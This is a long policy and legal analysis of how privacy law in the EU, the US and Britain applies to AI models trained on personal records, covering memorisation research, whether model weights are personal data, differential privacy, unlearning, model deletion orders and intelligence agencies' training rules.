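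Repetition in the training data is the clearest factor that makes a model more likely to reproduce records. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested a model with 7 billion weights by giving it the openings of training passages. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 0.9% of passages that occurred once in its data and 48.5% of those that occurred at least ten times, although the second group had only 26 passages. In a larger model, OLMo 3 32B, the rates were 0.2% and 2.8%. Earlier research, summarised in *Merlin* (2026), found that removing exact duplicates cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold, and that near-duplicates added to it almost as much as exact copies. A government that trained on yearly snapshots of its registers would repeat everybody's history many times, so it should merge the snapshots first.

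According to *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), larger models reproduce more training text, but true memorisation generally accounts for a smaller share of what they reproduce. Unusual personal histories are a separate concern because a model can predict them only by storing them, whereas it can predict typical ones from general patterns. Unusual histories are also the easiest to trace to a person.

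The closest evidence on a population model comes from hospital records. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) studied a model trained on de-identified, coded patient histories. Given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody as having a sensitive diagnosis. Given the first 50 codes of a record, excluding any directly related to the diagnosis, it flagged 202 patients as having a mental health condition. It was correct for 72% of them, but missed almost nine in ten of the patients who had one.

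Much of this may be inference rather than memory. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of certain immune cells, as a doctor might. But it also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its runs for a 48-year-old when the prompt revealed little more than a history of falls and a short emergency visit. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested such cases by changing only the patient's age. In the examples they show, the predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern rather than a memorised patient. They also tested diagnoses that appeared only once in the data and found two worrying results, both for conditions that point to the sensitive diagnosis. These findings are reassuring about one model, but a model trained on several linked registers would have far more details that could identify someone.

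### Are weights personal data?

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data, because they hold only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, and nothing in them relates to an identifiable person. In this view, storing the model does not count as processing personal data. People keep their rights over the training data and the system's inputs and outputs, but they cannot demand access to the weights or have them corrected or deleted. Unlawful training would not by itself make it unlawful to use the model.

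European regulators collectively took a stricter view that December in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB accepts that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate. But information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it, and the EDPB considers that details from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights. It treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about anyone in the training set is insignificant, whether from the weights directly or through queries. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

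A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to provide the evidence. According to the EDPB, successful tests against known attacks show only that the model resists those attacks. If a regulator cannot confirm the claim from the developer's documents, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Regulators may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one.

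The EDPB's approach fits the evidence better, because memorisation varies too much between models and items for one answer to apply to all of them. Hamburg's approach has a practical advantage, because most people who object to a model will care about what it outputs about them, and an agency can correct those outputs without changing the weights.

Some of what Cooper and colleagues count as memorised would hardly matter under the EDPB's test if an attacker could only send queries. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take longer to appear than the universe has existed. But anyone who has the weights can calculate the probability of a particular sequence directly. An attacker could compare versions of a woman's medical history with and without a psychiatric admission and see which one the model assigns the higher probability. The difference might reflect only general patterns, but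 medical histories suit this kind of guessing because the attacker has few alternatives to test.

### Three tests for the invented country's model

The three-register model would be hard to class as anonymous under the EDPB's test. The hospital model got better at predicting sensitive diagnoses as the researchers entered more of a patient's real record, and the ministries hold such records. An official at the benefits agency could enter someone's claims and see which diagnoses the model suggests. Restricting the model to employees, which normally counts in a developer's favour, is less reassuring here because employees are the people best placed to query it. A research version that stayed in a locked environment and produced only group findings would have a better chance of passing.

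If the model is not anonymous, the government needs a legal basis even to keep it, and people can assert rights over it that would be hard to fulfil. The ministry could show a woman what the model predicts from her history, but it could not give her the part of the weights that came from her records. It could correct the files of the 340,000 taxpayers who were linked to someone else's medical history, and their scores would change as soon as it ran the model again. The wrong links would still affect the weights until someone retrained the model. If Hamburg is right, the ministry would owe people only the corrected file and the new score.

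The US Privacy Act gives people much less protection, because it mainly covers records that an agency retrieves by name or another identifier. Weights trained on histories without names are not retrieved that way. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency must actually retrieve records by name, and that being able to do so is not enough. A model would come closer to being covered if officials queried it by Social Security number and it returned details it had memorised. If an agency files each person's score under their number, the scores form a system of records, but the model that produced them still does not.

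American tax law has a test closer to the EDPB's. Section 6103 protects information from tax returns unless it is in a form that cannot identify a particular taxpayer, directly or indirectly. A model trained on tax returns could fail that test if it revealed someone's income, even if nobody searched it by name.

### What the technical remedies cost

**De-identification.** Removing names from a register is easy because they are in known columns. Removing them from free text, such as doctors' letters and caseworkers' notes, is harder, and software misses many of them. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They estimated that face-blurring software had missed at least 100 million real faces, and the set still contained credit card and passport numbers. If the invented country had 500 million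 letters and its software cleaned 99% of them, five million would still contain names. Even if the software removed every name, some of the remaining histories would fit only one person.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the finished model. During training, the software caps each person's contribution to the weights and adds random noise to the sum of the contributions. The privacy budget, ε, measures the strength of this protection. If two datasets differ in one person's record, the probabilities of getting any particular model from them differ by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure.

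Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that his neighbour's record contains a psychiatric diagnosis. Under differential privacy with a budget of ε, whatever the model learned from her record can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. His estimate can rise to at most 10.9% if ε = 0.1, and 23% if ε = 1. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.7%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection, although a real attacker may learn far less. The budget also doesn't limit what he can infer from other people's records, for example that her combination of prescriptions usually goes with such a diagnosis.

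Differential privacy makes models less accurate. VaultGemma, a billion-weight language model that Google trained in 2025 with an ε of 2, performed roughly as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. A government with 60 million records would lose less accuracy than a hospital, because the same noise has less effect on a larger total. The loss would be greatest for small groups, such as the 570 or so patients with a very rare disease whom Foresight could cover only by using everyone's records.

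Developers can try to remove one person's influence from a model without retraining it from scratch, which is called unlearning. The reliable method has to be set up before training. The project team could split the population into 20 groups, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions. When someone demanded deletion, the team would retrain only one of the 20, but each model would be trained on only about 28 of those 570 patients. The alternative is to adjust the finished model until it no longer reproduces the item. This takes little computing power but is hard to verify, and researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten text after a little more training, or by storing the weights at lower precision. The EDPB mentions unlearning as a way to deal with complaints about memorised data, but does not treat it as proof of anonymity.

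Retraining from scratch removes a record's influence completely if the developer deletes the old model and any copies. This is very expensive for a leading general-purpose model, but a population model can be much smaller. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so one pass of the invented country's 10.5 billion events through a billion weights takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, if each event is one token. One modern AI chip could do that in two or three days. Several passes and some failed attempts would still cost little compared with assembling the data. The government could therefore retrain every few months and leave out everyone who had won a deletion claim in the meantime, which weakens any argument that deletion is impractical.

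### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook profiles, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The company had announced its closure the year before, so probably nobody lost a working product because of the order. A 2021 settlement had more effect. It required Everalbum, a photo app company that had misled users about face recognition, to delete the models it had built from users' photos and confirm this under penalty of perjury. Later settlements, including one with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, have similar terms. Because companies usually agree to such terms, courts have rarely had to decide how far the FTC's power extends, but it does not extend to federal agencies.

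The Center for American Progress' *A 21st Century Privacy Act* proposes that Congress impose the same duty on agencies. After an official finding that an agency had unlawfully collected, shared or used data, the agency would have to delete the data, any model built with it and the model's outputs. Nobody could rebuild the model from the same unlawful data. Contractors and state governments that received the data would have similar duties. An agency could delay deletion for up to 90 days if it would seriously disrupt an essential service, and for 90 more only if a federal judge agreed. It could keep a model if it proved that the unlawful data was trivial. Individuals could sue to enforce these duties.

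The proposal would fill a gap, since the Privacy Act doesn't expressly require an agency to delete the data, let alone a model trained on it. The time limits look workable for a population model that a team can retrain in weeks. Deleting outputs and reversing decisions would be harder, because many people could be depending on claims the model had approved correctly. The Center for American Progress also admits that it is unclear what evidence would show that a particular model was trained on unlawful data. Without records of what each training run used, an agency could deny having used that data.

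According to an EDPB opinion, European regulators can already order a developer to erase unlawfully used data or, if that is not enough and the measure is proportionate, the model itself. The EDPB says they should consider whether retraining would solve the problem. However, if a developer trains a model unlawfully and then proves that it is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation. Regulators can still punish the original training, but a ministry might accept a reprimand in exchange for a working model.

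### What a court could do about a state's model

Suppose a court finds that the invented country's health service broke the law by handing over its register, and by then the benefits agency is using the model. The quickest remedy would be to ban use of the model, as Judge Chhabria did with the Medicaid records, because the judge would not need to decide whether weights are personal data. A ban could also be lifted if the agency won on appeal, and it would preserve the model as evidence.

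Deletion is harder to order and to check. The Hague court refused to order the destruction of all of SyRI's data partly because the request was too general, so claimants should name the finished model, its earlier saved versions, any models fine-tuned from it, and the copies held by contractors. A court could require a sworn statement like Everalbum's, or let an independent expert inspect the training logs. An intelligence agency's copy might be out of reach, and rules written for deleting intelligence files are poorly suited to model weights.

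American judges would also have to find authority to order deletion, because the Privacy Act does not expressly give it to them. A claimant could argue that setting aside the unlawful transfer under the Administrative Procedure Act requires undoing its results, including the model. The government would reply that the weights are not records and that they have not harmed the claimant. No American court appears to have ordered a federal agency to destroy a model on this ground. Judge Cote has yet to decide on a remedy even for the OPM disclosures, where the dispute is about access to files.

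A middle course would be to order the benefits agency to retrain the model without the health register by a set date, and let it use the old model until then. The new model would be somewhat less accurate, but claimants would not have to wait while officials went back to checking everything by hand. However, the government could ask parliament to authorise the transfer it had made unlawfully. If parliament agreed, and the health service still had the register, the project team could have a model almost identical to the old one within weeks.

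## What may American security agencies train on?

American intelligence and police agencies work under looser privacy rules than the tax office or the benefits agencies. Congress gave them several partial exemptions from the Privacy Act, but no single clause frees them from all of it. Otherwise, the main limits on them are rules that the executive branch wrote for itself and can rewrite without Congress, as President Trump did with some of these rules in June 2026.

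### What each Privacy Act exemption removes

According to the Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020), an agency's head must issue a rule to exempt a system of records, naming the system and giving reasons for the exemption. The matching exclusion needs no such rule, because it is part of the definition of a matching program.

| Provision | What it can remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
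| General exemption, for CIA systems and for criminal records held by police agencies | People's right to see and correct their records; the duties to keep only relevant and necessary information and to keep it accurate enough for fair decisions; most lawsuits | The ban on disclosure; a log of disclosures; a public notice of the system and its routine uses; 30 days' notice of new uses; limits on recording political and religious activity; criminal penalties |
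| Specific exemption for classified records | The right to see and correct records; the duty to keep only relevant and necessary information | The ban on disclosure; the accuracy duty; lawsuits over other breaches |
| Exclusion of foreign counterintelligence matching from the 1988 Act | The written agreement, the data integrity board and the independent check before an agency cuts a benefit | The ban on disclosure and the rest of the 1974 Act |

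None of these provisions lifts the ban on disclosing records to another agency. An exemption covers only the agency's own systems, so it does not help the CIA obtain a register from the IRS or the health department. The agency holding the register still needs a routine use or another exception to disclose it, and tax returns have their own secrecy rule. That rule lets the IRS give intelligence agencies some information for terrorism work on written request, but far less than the whole register.

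The CIA has claimed fewer exemptions than the Act allows. Its rule, eCFR's *General exemptions*, gives a near-total exemption only to polygraph records, and keeps the duties of relevance and accuracy even for those. But the CIA can refuse to show people any document that another American public agency supplied, and it has exempted such refusals from judicial review. If the health department lawfully gave the CIA a patient's file, the patient could therefore get the department's original but probably not the CIA's copy. The Justice Department has gone further with its foreign intelligence and counterintelligence files. eCFR's *Exemption of National Security Division Systems* exempts them from the duties of relevance and accuracy and from the Act's provision for lawsuits, to the extent that the material qualifies.

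Exemption from the relevance duty matters most for training. The duty is the closest the Privacy Act comes to the European rule on limiting data, and an agency exempt from it can keep information merely because a model might learn from it. The CIA's exemption has no limit on content, but the police exemption covers only identifying data on offenders, files compiled for a criminal investigation, and reports from the stages of prosecution and punishment. A training set on millions of people whom nobody suspects would be hard to fit into any of these categories.

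The U.S. Code also forbids agencies, whatever other exemptions they have, to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as speech, worship and protest. The exceptions are records that a statute or the person concerned authorises, and records that fall within an authorised law enforcement activity. A file of Americans' political posts, labelled by author and stored for training, would need to fall under one of these exceptions. The FBI could often claim the law enforcement exception, while the CIA, which has no police powers, would find that harder.

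The Privacy Act's limits on security agencies are hard to enforce in court. When the general exemption applies, the Act gives judges no power to inspect disputed files privately. A court in Virginia held in 2004 that once an agency exempts a record system, people lose any claim they might have had. Courts have disagreed about whether an exemption also blocks lawsuits over duties that agencies cannot waive, and a federal appeals court held in 2011 that it does not.

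The 1988 matching rules apply only to federal benefits and payroll, so the counterintelligence exclusion has less effect than it appears to. Even without it, the rules wouldn't cover an agency that compared tax files with travel records to find spies. They also don't cover comparisons with private companies' data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*.

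### The executive order behind the rules

Most of what an intelligence agency may do with data on Americans depends on Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. It allows the agencies, now 18 of them, to collect, keep or share information on "United States persons" only under procedures that each agency's head sets and the Attorney General approves. The term covers citizens and known permanent residents, along with some groups and companies. The order also bars the agencies from collecting foreign intelligence to learn about Americans' domestic activities, which would be a serious obstacle to an agency that asked for everyone's benefit claims.

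Each agency has its own guidelines, but they work similarly. Information counts as collected once the agency receives it for intelligence purposes. From then on, officials must limit how long they keep it, who sees it and how they search it. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) uses the Defense Department's guidelines as an example. Analysts there may keep unevaluated information on Americans for at most five years. Searches of it must serve the mission, be narrowly framed and have a written justification. Before a large volume of it is shared, senior officials must certify that a smaller amount would not be enough.

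An American who thinks an agency has broken these guidelines cannot sue under the order itself. Inspectors general, agency lawyers and congressional committees oversee compliance, and a president can amend the order without a vote in Congress. This makes it weaker protection than a statute. But in daily work it may restrain officials more than the Privacy Act does, because it governs searches and internal use as well as disclosure.

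### What the 2024 guidance decided about models

In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, released the first guidance on how these rules apply to AI. It covers foundation models, also called general-purpose models. The guidance, archived by AGORA as *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), distinguishes buying a model from changing one.

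Buying a model is not by itself "collection" of its training data, even if that data included Americans' personal information. The answer could differ if the agency could get at the original data, for instance by reverse-engineering the model, and had the authority and intention to do so. Before buying, an agency should look into the training data as far as practicable.

If an agency fine-tunes a model on information that its guidelines cover, all the relevant rules on use, searching, retention and sharing apply. The agency needs an authorised purpose and must decide beforehand that the use complies with them. The same rules apply when it connects a model to a database for retrieval. An agency that has trained a model on its own collection must get separate clearance before sharing the model with another agency.

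If an analyst saves or uses information that a model returns and the agency does not already hold, the agency should presume that it has collected that information. If officials fine-tuned the model on data gathered under Executive Order 12333, the order's search rules apply to their prompts.

If the invented country's intelligence service worked under this guidance, it could buy a chatbot that its developer had trained on billions of web pages full of citizens' names, without having to treat those pages as intelligence files. If the service then fine-tuned the chatbot on 10,000 intercepted emails that mentioned citizens, the rules for intercepted emails would apply to the training and to the questions analysts later asked the model.

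### Does this stop agencies from building their own AI?

Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, agrees with the rule on buying but argues that the rule on changing models makes little sense because it applies database rules to model weights. An agency that must delete one document after fine-tuning may have to retrain or discard the whole model. The sharing rules could require every user to have clearance for all the training data. The search rules were written for retrieving stored records, which a prompt does not do.

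Feldman expects cautious agency lawyers to conclude that their agencies cannot develop any models in-house. The agencies would then buy commercial systems that they can't inspect or adapt, and become dependent on companies with other priorities. Retrieval would be legally safer, but he thinks a fine-tuned model may perform better.

He proposes a safe harbour, a set of conditions that would exempt a model from the database rules. The agency would have to show that the model does not memorise its training data, test the model with simulated attacks and filter personal information out of its answers. In the longer term, he wants the Attorney General's guidelines to distinguish storing a document from learning from it, so that the rules apply to what users see.

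Feldman's account of the mismatch is convincing, but his claim that the rules prevent in-house development is too strong. The guidance expressly allows agencies to modify models, and the full rules apply only when covered information is involved. An agency can therefore teach a model a great deal about its work without using anyone's personal records. Feldman's own example, Defense Llama, is already running on classified networks. Scale AI made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on military doctrine, the laws of war and intelligence guides.

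ODNI's later directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also contradicts him. It provides for agencies to train and fine-tune models, or have others do so for them. They may use artificial data, or data that they obtained and use lawfully, including under Executive Order 12333 and the Privacy Act. Agencies must register each model and track its origins. These requirements are burdens, but they assume that agencies are allowed to make models.

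The retention problem is real but easier to manage than Feldman implies. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a bought model with 70 billion weights on two million documents of 1,000 tokens each. One pass takes about 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 14 times as many as the invented country's population model needed. That is about five weeks on one modern chip, or a day on 35. The agency could start again from the bought model every month and leave out any documents whose retention period had expired. It would still have to repeat its testing, which may take longer than the training.

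The search rule is also more workable than Feldman suggests. Analysts can log a prompt and write down a reason for it as easily as they can for a database search. If someone asks about a named American, the risk to that person is the same whether the answer comes from a table or a model's weights. Feldman is right that "query" is the wrong word for most prompts, such as a request to translate a cable.

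A weakness of the safe harbour is that it covers only leaks. An analyst could remove the name from an American's travel and payment history, enter the history into a model and ask whether it resembles those of known foreign agents. A model that had memorised nothing could still answer, and a filter for personal details would find nothing to remove. The agency would have used many people's records to cast suspicion on one of them, and under Feldman's reform the training could escape the rules that now require an authorised purpose. A better version would relax the retention and sharing rules for models that pass the tests but keep the purpose requirement.

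ODNI's directive already uses something like Feldman's test to protect government secrets. Officials must decide whether a model has "the reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" classified data. If so, they mark its output at the highest classification of anything it has been exposed to. If not, they classify each output as they would any comparable document. Feldman could fairly ask why lawyers accept a memorisation test for secrets but not for Americans' personal data. One answer is that keeping a secret hidden is enough to protect it, but inferences can harm people even when they reveal no record.

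### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It replaced a Biden memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". The new memorandum directs agencies to adapt commercial or openly available models first, but they may customise models or develop their own where security or mission limits make those unsuitable. This permission further weakens Feldman's claim, but it does not change the rules on data.

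The memorandum departs most from the earlier approach on sharing. It directs agencies to make their AI available to each other where possible, and senior officials had 120 days, until early October, to begin joint exchanges of data and models. These exchanges must be consistent with existing authorities, so the Privacy Act and the Attorney General's guidelines still apply. But the 2024 guidance treated each transfer of a model trained on an agency's collection as needing its own legal review, and a standing exchange encourages officials to do one review for many models.

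The Biden memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, listed others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum safeguards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that NSPM-11 has no equivalent, though NSPM-11 does forbid unlawful surveillance. It also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September. The policy is meant to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. Because the annex is classified, the public cannot judge any safeguards it contains.

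EPIC also criticises the memorandum for referring to the privacy of "American citizens", when the law protects many noncitizens too. The wording cannot remove permanent residents' protection under the Privacy Act or Executive Order 12333, because the memorandum is subject to applicable law and does not amend the order. The wording could still influence the policies that agencies write.

It is uncertain whether the 2024 interim guidance is still in effect. It tied its review schedule to the Biden memorandum and directed agencies to follow the accompanying framework, so it could easily count as "associated guidance". But it is also government lawyers' interpretation of an executive order that remains in force. The agencies' web page, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, still listed the guidance in July 2026. However, the page also listed the Biden framework,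 which NSPM-11 almost certainly rescinded, so it may have been out of date. The guidance was due for review every six months, and Feldman found that ODNI had published no revision.

Without the guidance, agencies would still have to follow the Attorney General's guidelines whenever they trained on covered information. ODNI's directive repeats that duty, citing statutes and the executive order as its authority. The directive's requirements for impact assessments and risk management are less secure, because they refer to the Biden memorandum and framework. Without the guidance, agencies would lose the written assurance that buying a model is not collection. The public would lose the statement that a prompt can count as a search, and the requirement of separate review before agencies share a model trained on their files.

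### Data that agencies buy

An agency that cannot get a register from another department may be able to buy similar data. Data brokers sell addresses, property records, phone locations and browsing histories, some of which come from public registers. The Privacy Act's ban on disclosure applies to federal agencies but not to the companies that sell them data. If officials file the purchased data under people's names, the Act's duties on notice and accuracy apply, subject to its exemptions.

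In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to demand a person's past location records from a phone company. Agencies argue that the ruling does not cover data they buy, because they force no one to hand it over and any customer could buy the same data. The Defense Department's guidelines treat information that the public can buy as publicly available, which supports this argument. In letters that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed that it buys records of Americans' internet use without a warrant.

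In 2024, ODNI issued a policy on commercially available information that requires extra safeguards for sensitive data. ODNI's AI directive lists that policy among the rules for training. Agencies may therefore train on purchased data, subject to conditions. Brokers don't sell tax returns or hospital files, so agencies cannot buy the equivalent of the invented country's three registers. They can, however, buy data on people's movements and contacts, which no register contains.

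Congress could close this route. A bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee, S. 3893, would restrict government purchases of Americans' data, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. On 12 November 2026, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to end these purchases, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Security officials reply that a ban would stop American analysts from buying data that foreign governments and private companies could still buy.

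### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Purchased data was at the centre of an argument between the Defense Department and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in early 2026. The department wanted its AI suppliers to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and browsing, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. In late February Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, after which Anthropic sued.

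The government's position has a sound democratic basis, since voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the managers of an AI company. Its weakness is that "lawful" covers a lot in this field, so a contract that bans mass surveillance can stop an analysis that no statute forbids. But a contract protects the public poorly, because the two parties can change it privately and the government can replace a supplier that refuses with a less scrupulous one.

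NSPM-11 strengthened the government's position by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the agencies' missions depend. It does not use the phrase "all lawful uses". Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The requirement clearly covers a supplier that can switch off access, but it is arguable whether it covers one that only prohibits certain uses in its terms.

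### Surveillance data and the status of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages that Americans sent to those foreigners. The 2024 guidance told agencies to coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI before fine-tuning a model on information obtained under FISA, but did not forbid training on it. Agencies must also follow the court-approved procedures that limit how they keep and search the information.

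Section 702 was repealed automatically on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not extended it (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). Surveillance can continue until existing court orders expire, on 17 March 2027 according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, without new legislation, agencies would generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause, and would have far less new material to train on. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress sits. Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms, and by 18 November negotiators had not settled whether to include renewal in the annual defence bill.

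The main reform under discussion would require a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans' communications, but it might not cover AI trained on those messages. Congress defined a query under Section 702 as the use of search terms to retrieve communications from "electronic and data storage systems". An analyst who asks a fine-tuned model about a named American retrieves nothing from storage in the ordinary sense, though the answer may draw on that person's messages. If Congress requires a warrant but keeps this definition, agency lawyers could argue that such prompts need no warrant. Congress could prevent this by defining a query to include any prompt about an identified American given to a model trained on the data.

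## How far do national security exemptions reach in other countries?

Britain regulates its intelligence agencies' training data more directly than the United States does. A British agency needs a warrant or formal authorisation to keep a large dataset about people who are mostly of no interest to it, even if it only wants to use the data to train a model. EU law leaves most such questions to the member states. India's privacy act lets the government exempt security bodies completely. Israel's military intelligence has reportedly trained a language model on intercepted calls and messages.

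### What a British agency needs before it keeps a dataset

British law calls a set of personal information a bulk personal dataset if most of the people in it are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the intelligence services. Telephone directories and tax registers both fit the definition. The three services (MI5 for domestic security, MI6 for foreign intelligence and GCHQ for communications) have used such datasets for more than a century, but a parliamentary committee first made this public in 2015. The next year a tribunal ruled that the practice had violated the right to private life while it was secret.

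Since 2018, Part 7 of the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has required a warrant to keep or examine a bulk dataset. The warrant can cover a type of dataset (a class warrant) or a single dataset (a specific warrant). A minister must decide that the warrant is proportionate and necessary for national security, for fighting serious crime or for certain economic interests. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve the decision, a process officials call the double lock.

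Agencies always need a specific warrant for health records, and the minister must find the case for it exceptional and compelling, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). IPCO, the office that oversees the agencies, cannot publish whether they have ever used this power. In 2024 the commissioners considered 159 applications for bulk dataset warrants and refused one. The low refusal rate could mean that the check is weak or that agencies prepare their applications carefully.

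Part 7 regulates keeping and examining data but not acquiring it. It also applies only to the three agencies, so police forces and ministries with equally large datasets follow ordinary data protection law.

### Why the agencies wanted lighter rules for machine learning

In January 2023 the UK government asked Lord Anderson, a barrister who had reviewed these powers before, to consider changes to the Act. His *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) confirms that the intelligence agencies train models on bulk datasets. GCHQ's researchers used these datasets to build a search model that finds a term in both English and a foreign language, then ran it on other material GCHQ held under warrant. MI5 develops models that spot firearms in images, using examples labelled by its analysts.

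The agencies complained that Part 7 was badly suited to this work. Developers improve a model by trial and error, swapping one set of training data for another, but each new set could need its own paperwork. At MI5, the median time to get a new warrant, from identifying the data to a judge's approval, was more than three months between 2018 and 2023. Officials also had to check each dataset for sensitive material, which was hardly feasible for text from billions of web pages. Companies working with the agencies could use the same public data immediately. Anderson heard that data scientists were spending months on warrants for standard open datasets.

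These complaints are a better argument for a lighter check on public data than for removing the judge. The agencies called the double lock "reasonably efficient", and Anderson attributed most of the burden to the work before and after it. MI5 also hoped to halve its delays by simplifying its own procedures. Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, told him that the existing safeguards were inadequate.

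Anderson accepted a new category for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The agencies estimated that it would cover about 20% of the datasets at MI5 and MI6 and 8% of those at GCHQ. They had proposed to approve these datasets themselves. Anderson insisted that a judge approve them first, because the agencies "will always have an interest" in putting a dataset in the category with lighter rules.

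### Who approves a low-privacy dataset

Parliament adopted the idea in the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, which added Part 7A to the 2016 Act. Part 7A applies if the people in a dataset could have "no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy" in the data. The head of the agency, or an official acting for them, grants the authorisation. The UK government's code of practice for the agencies, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), says a Judicial Commissioner must normally approve it first.

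There are two exceptions. In urgent cases the commissioner can give approval afterwards. The agency can also ask a commissioner to approve a whole category in advance, such as published news archives, and then add each new archive without consulting a judge.

Anderson recommended that a minister authorise each category before a commissioner approved it, but Part 7A gives that decision to the agency head, and the minister receives an annual report. The commissioner reviews only whether the agency reasonably concluded that people expect little privacy, while the agency itself decides whether it needs the data. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* objects that the regime lacks safeguards against abuse that the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The objection is strongest for categories, because once a category is approved, nobody outside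 the agency has to look at a new dataset in it before officials start using it.

Under the code, data that would not normally qualify for lighter treatment may do so if an agency will use it only to develop capabilities, for example by building and testing machine learning models. An agency can define a category by that purpose, though it then needs separate authorisation for any other use. The argument for this is that training intrudes less than searching, because nobody looks up a particular person.

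IPCO agrees that the intended use matters but does not accept that training necessarily lowers the expectation of privacy. It thinks some purposes "might actually suggest the contrary". This position is sounder because people whose emails helped to train a translation model lose little privacy, whereas a model that infers religion or illness from ordinary records could expose many people, including some who were not in the training data. Commissioners can apply this view whenever an agency submits a category for training. IPCO had already raised concerns about how the agencies defined their first draft categories.

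### Could administrative records qualify?

Under the statutory factors, the invented country's registers do not seem to be low-privacy data, although Anderson's examples of such data include "public and official records". Officials must consider the nature of the data, whether people published it or agreed to its publication, whether an editor controlled the publication, how widely known the data is, and how much others have already used it in public. Taxpayers' incomes are private, the law compels people to report them, and the tax office does not publish its register. A register of company directors that anyone can search would probably qualify as low-privacy data.

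A tax register that hackers had posted online would be harder to classify. Anderson considered a similar case and thought that availability should not decide the matter if the data was sensitive and few people knew about it. According to the UK government, an agency may also take into account that data on citizens' lives is routinely available in bulk in some countries, free or for a payment. A foreign population's records could therefore qualify when similar records about British residents would not.

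Records that fail the test remain under Part 7, so an agency can still train on them if it obtains a warrant. The agencies normally need a judge's approval either for a particular bulk dataset or for the type it belongs to. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* is therefore too strong on training data when it concludes that British intelligence agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences". The description is fairer once a model is finished. Anderson expected the law to focus less on how agencies obtain bulk data and more on how they use it, and IPCO has only recently begun asking about AI in its inspections.

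### What EU law leaves to member states

Because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, neither the GDPR nor the directive on police data applies to the work of intelligence services. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that anyone, including a contractor, supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the police later use such a system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. Even then, the Act would not settle whether the training was lawful, because it bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others but mostly leaves data protection law to determine when a state may use personal data.

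The EU Court of Justice narrowed the national security exemption in *Privacy International*, decided on 6 October 2020. The case concerned British rules that required phone and internet companies to send the intelligence agencies data about all their users' communications, though not the content. The British government argued that national security put the rules outside EU law. The court disagreed, because the companies had to process the data to transfer it, and EU law governs that processing. It held that a state may not require such general and indiscriminate transfers, even for national security.

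On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the court gave French and Belgian authorities more freedom. A government may order companies to retain everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time if it faces a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the order. Governments may also have the data analysed automatically under similar conditions, but a person must re-examine each positive result.

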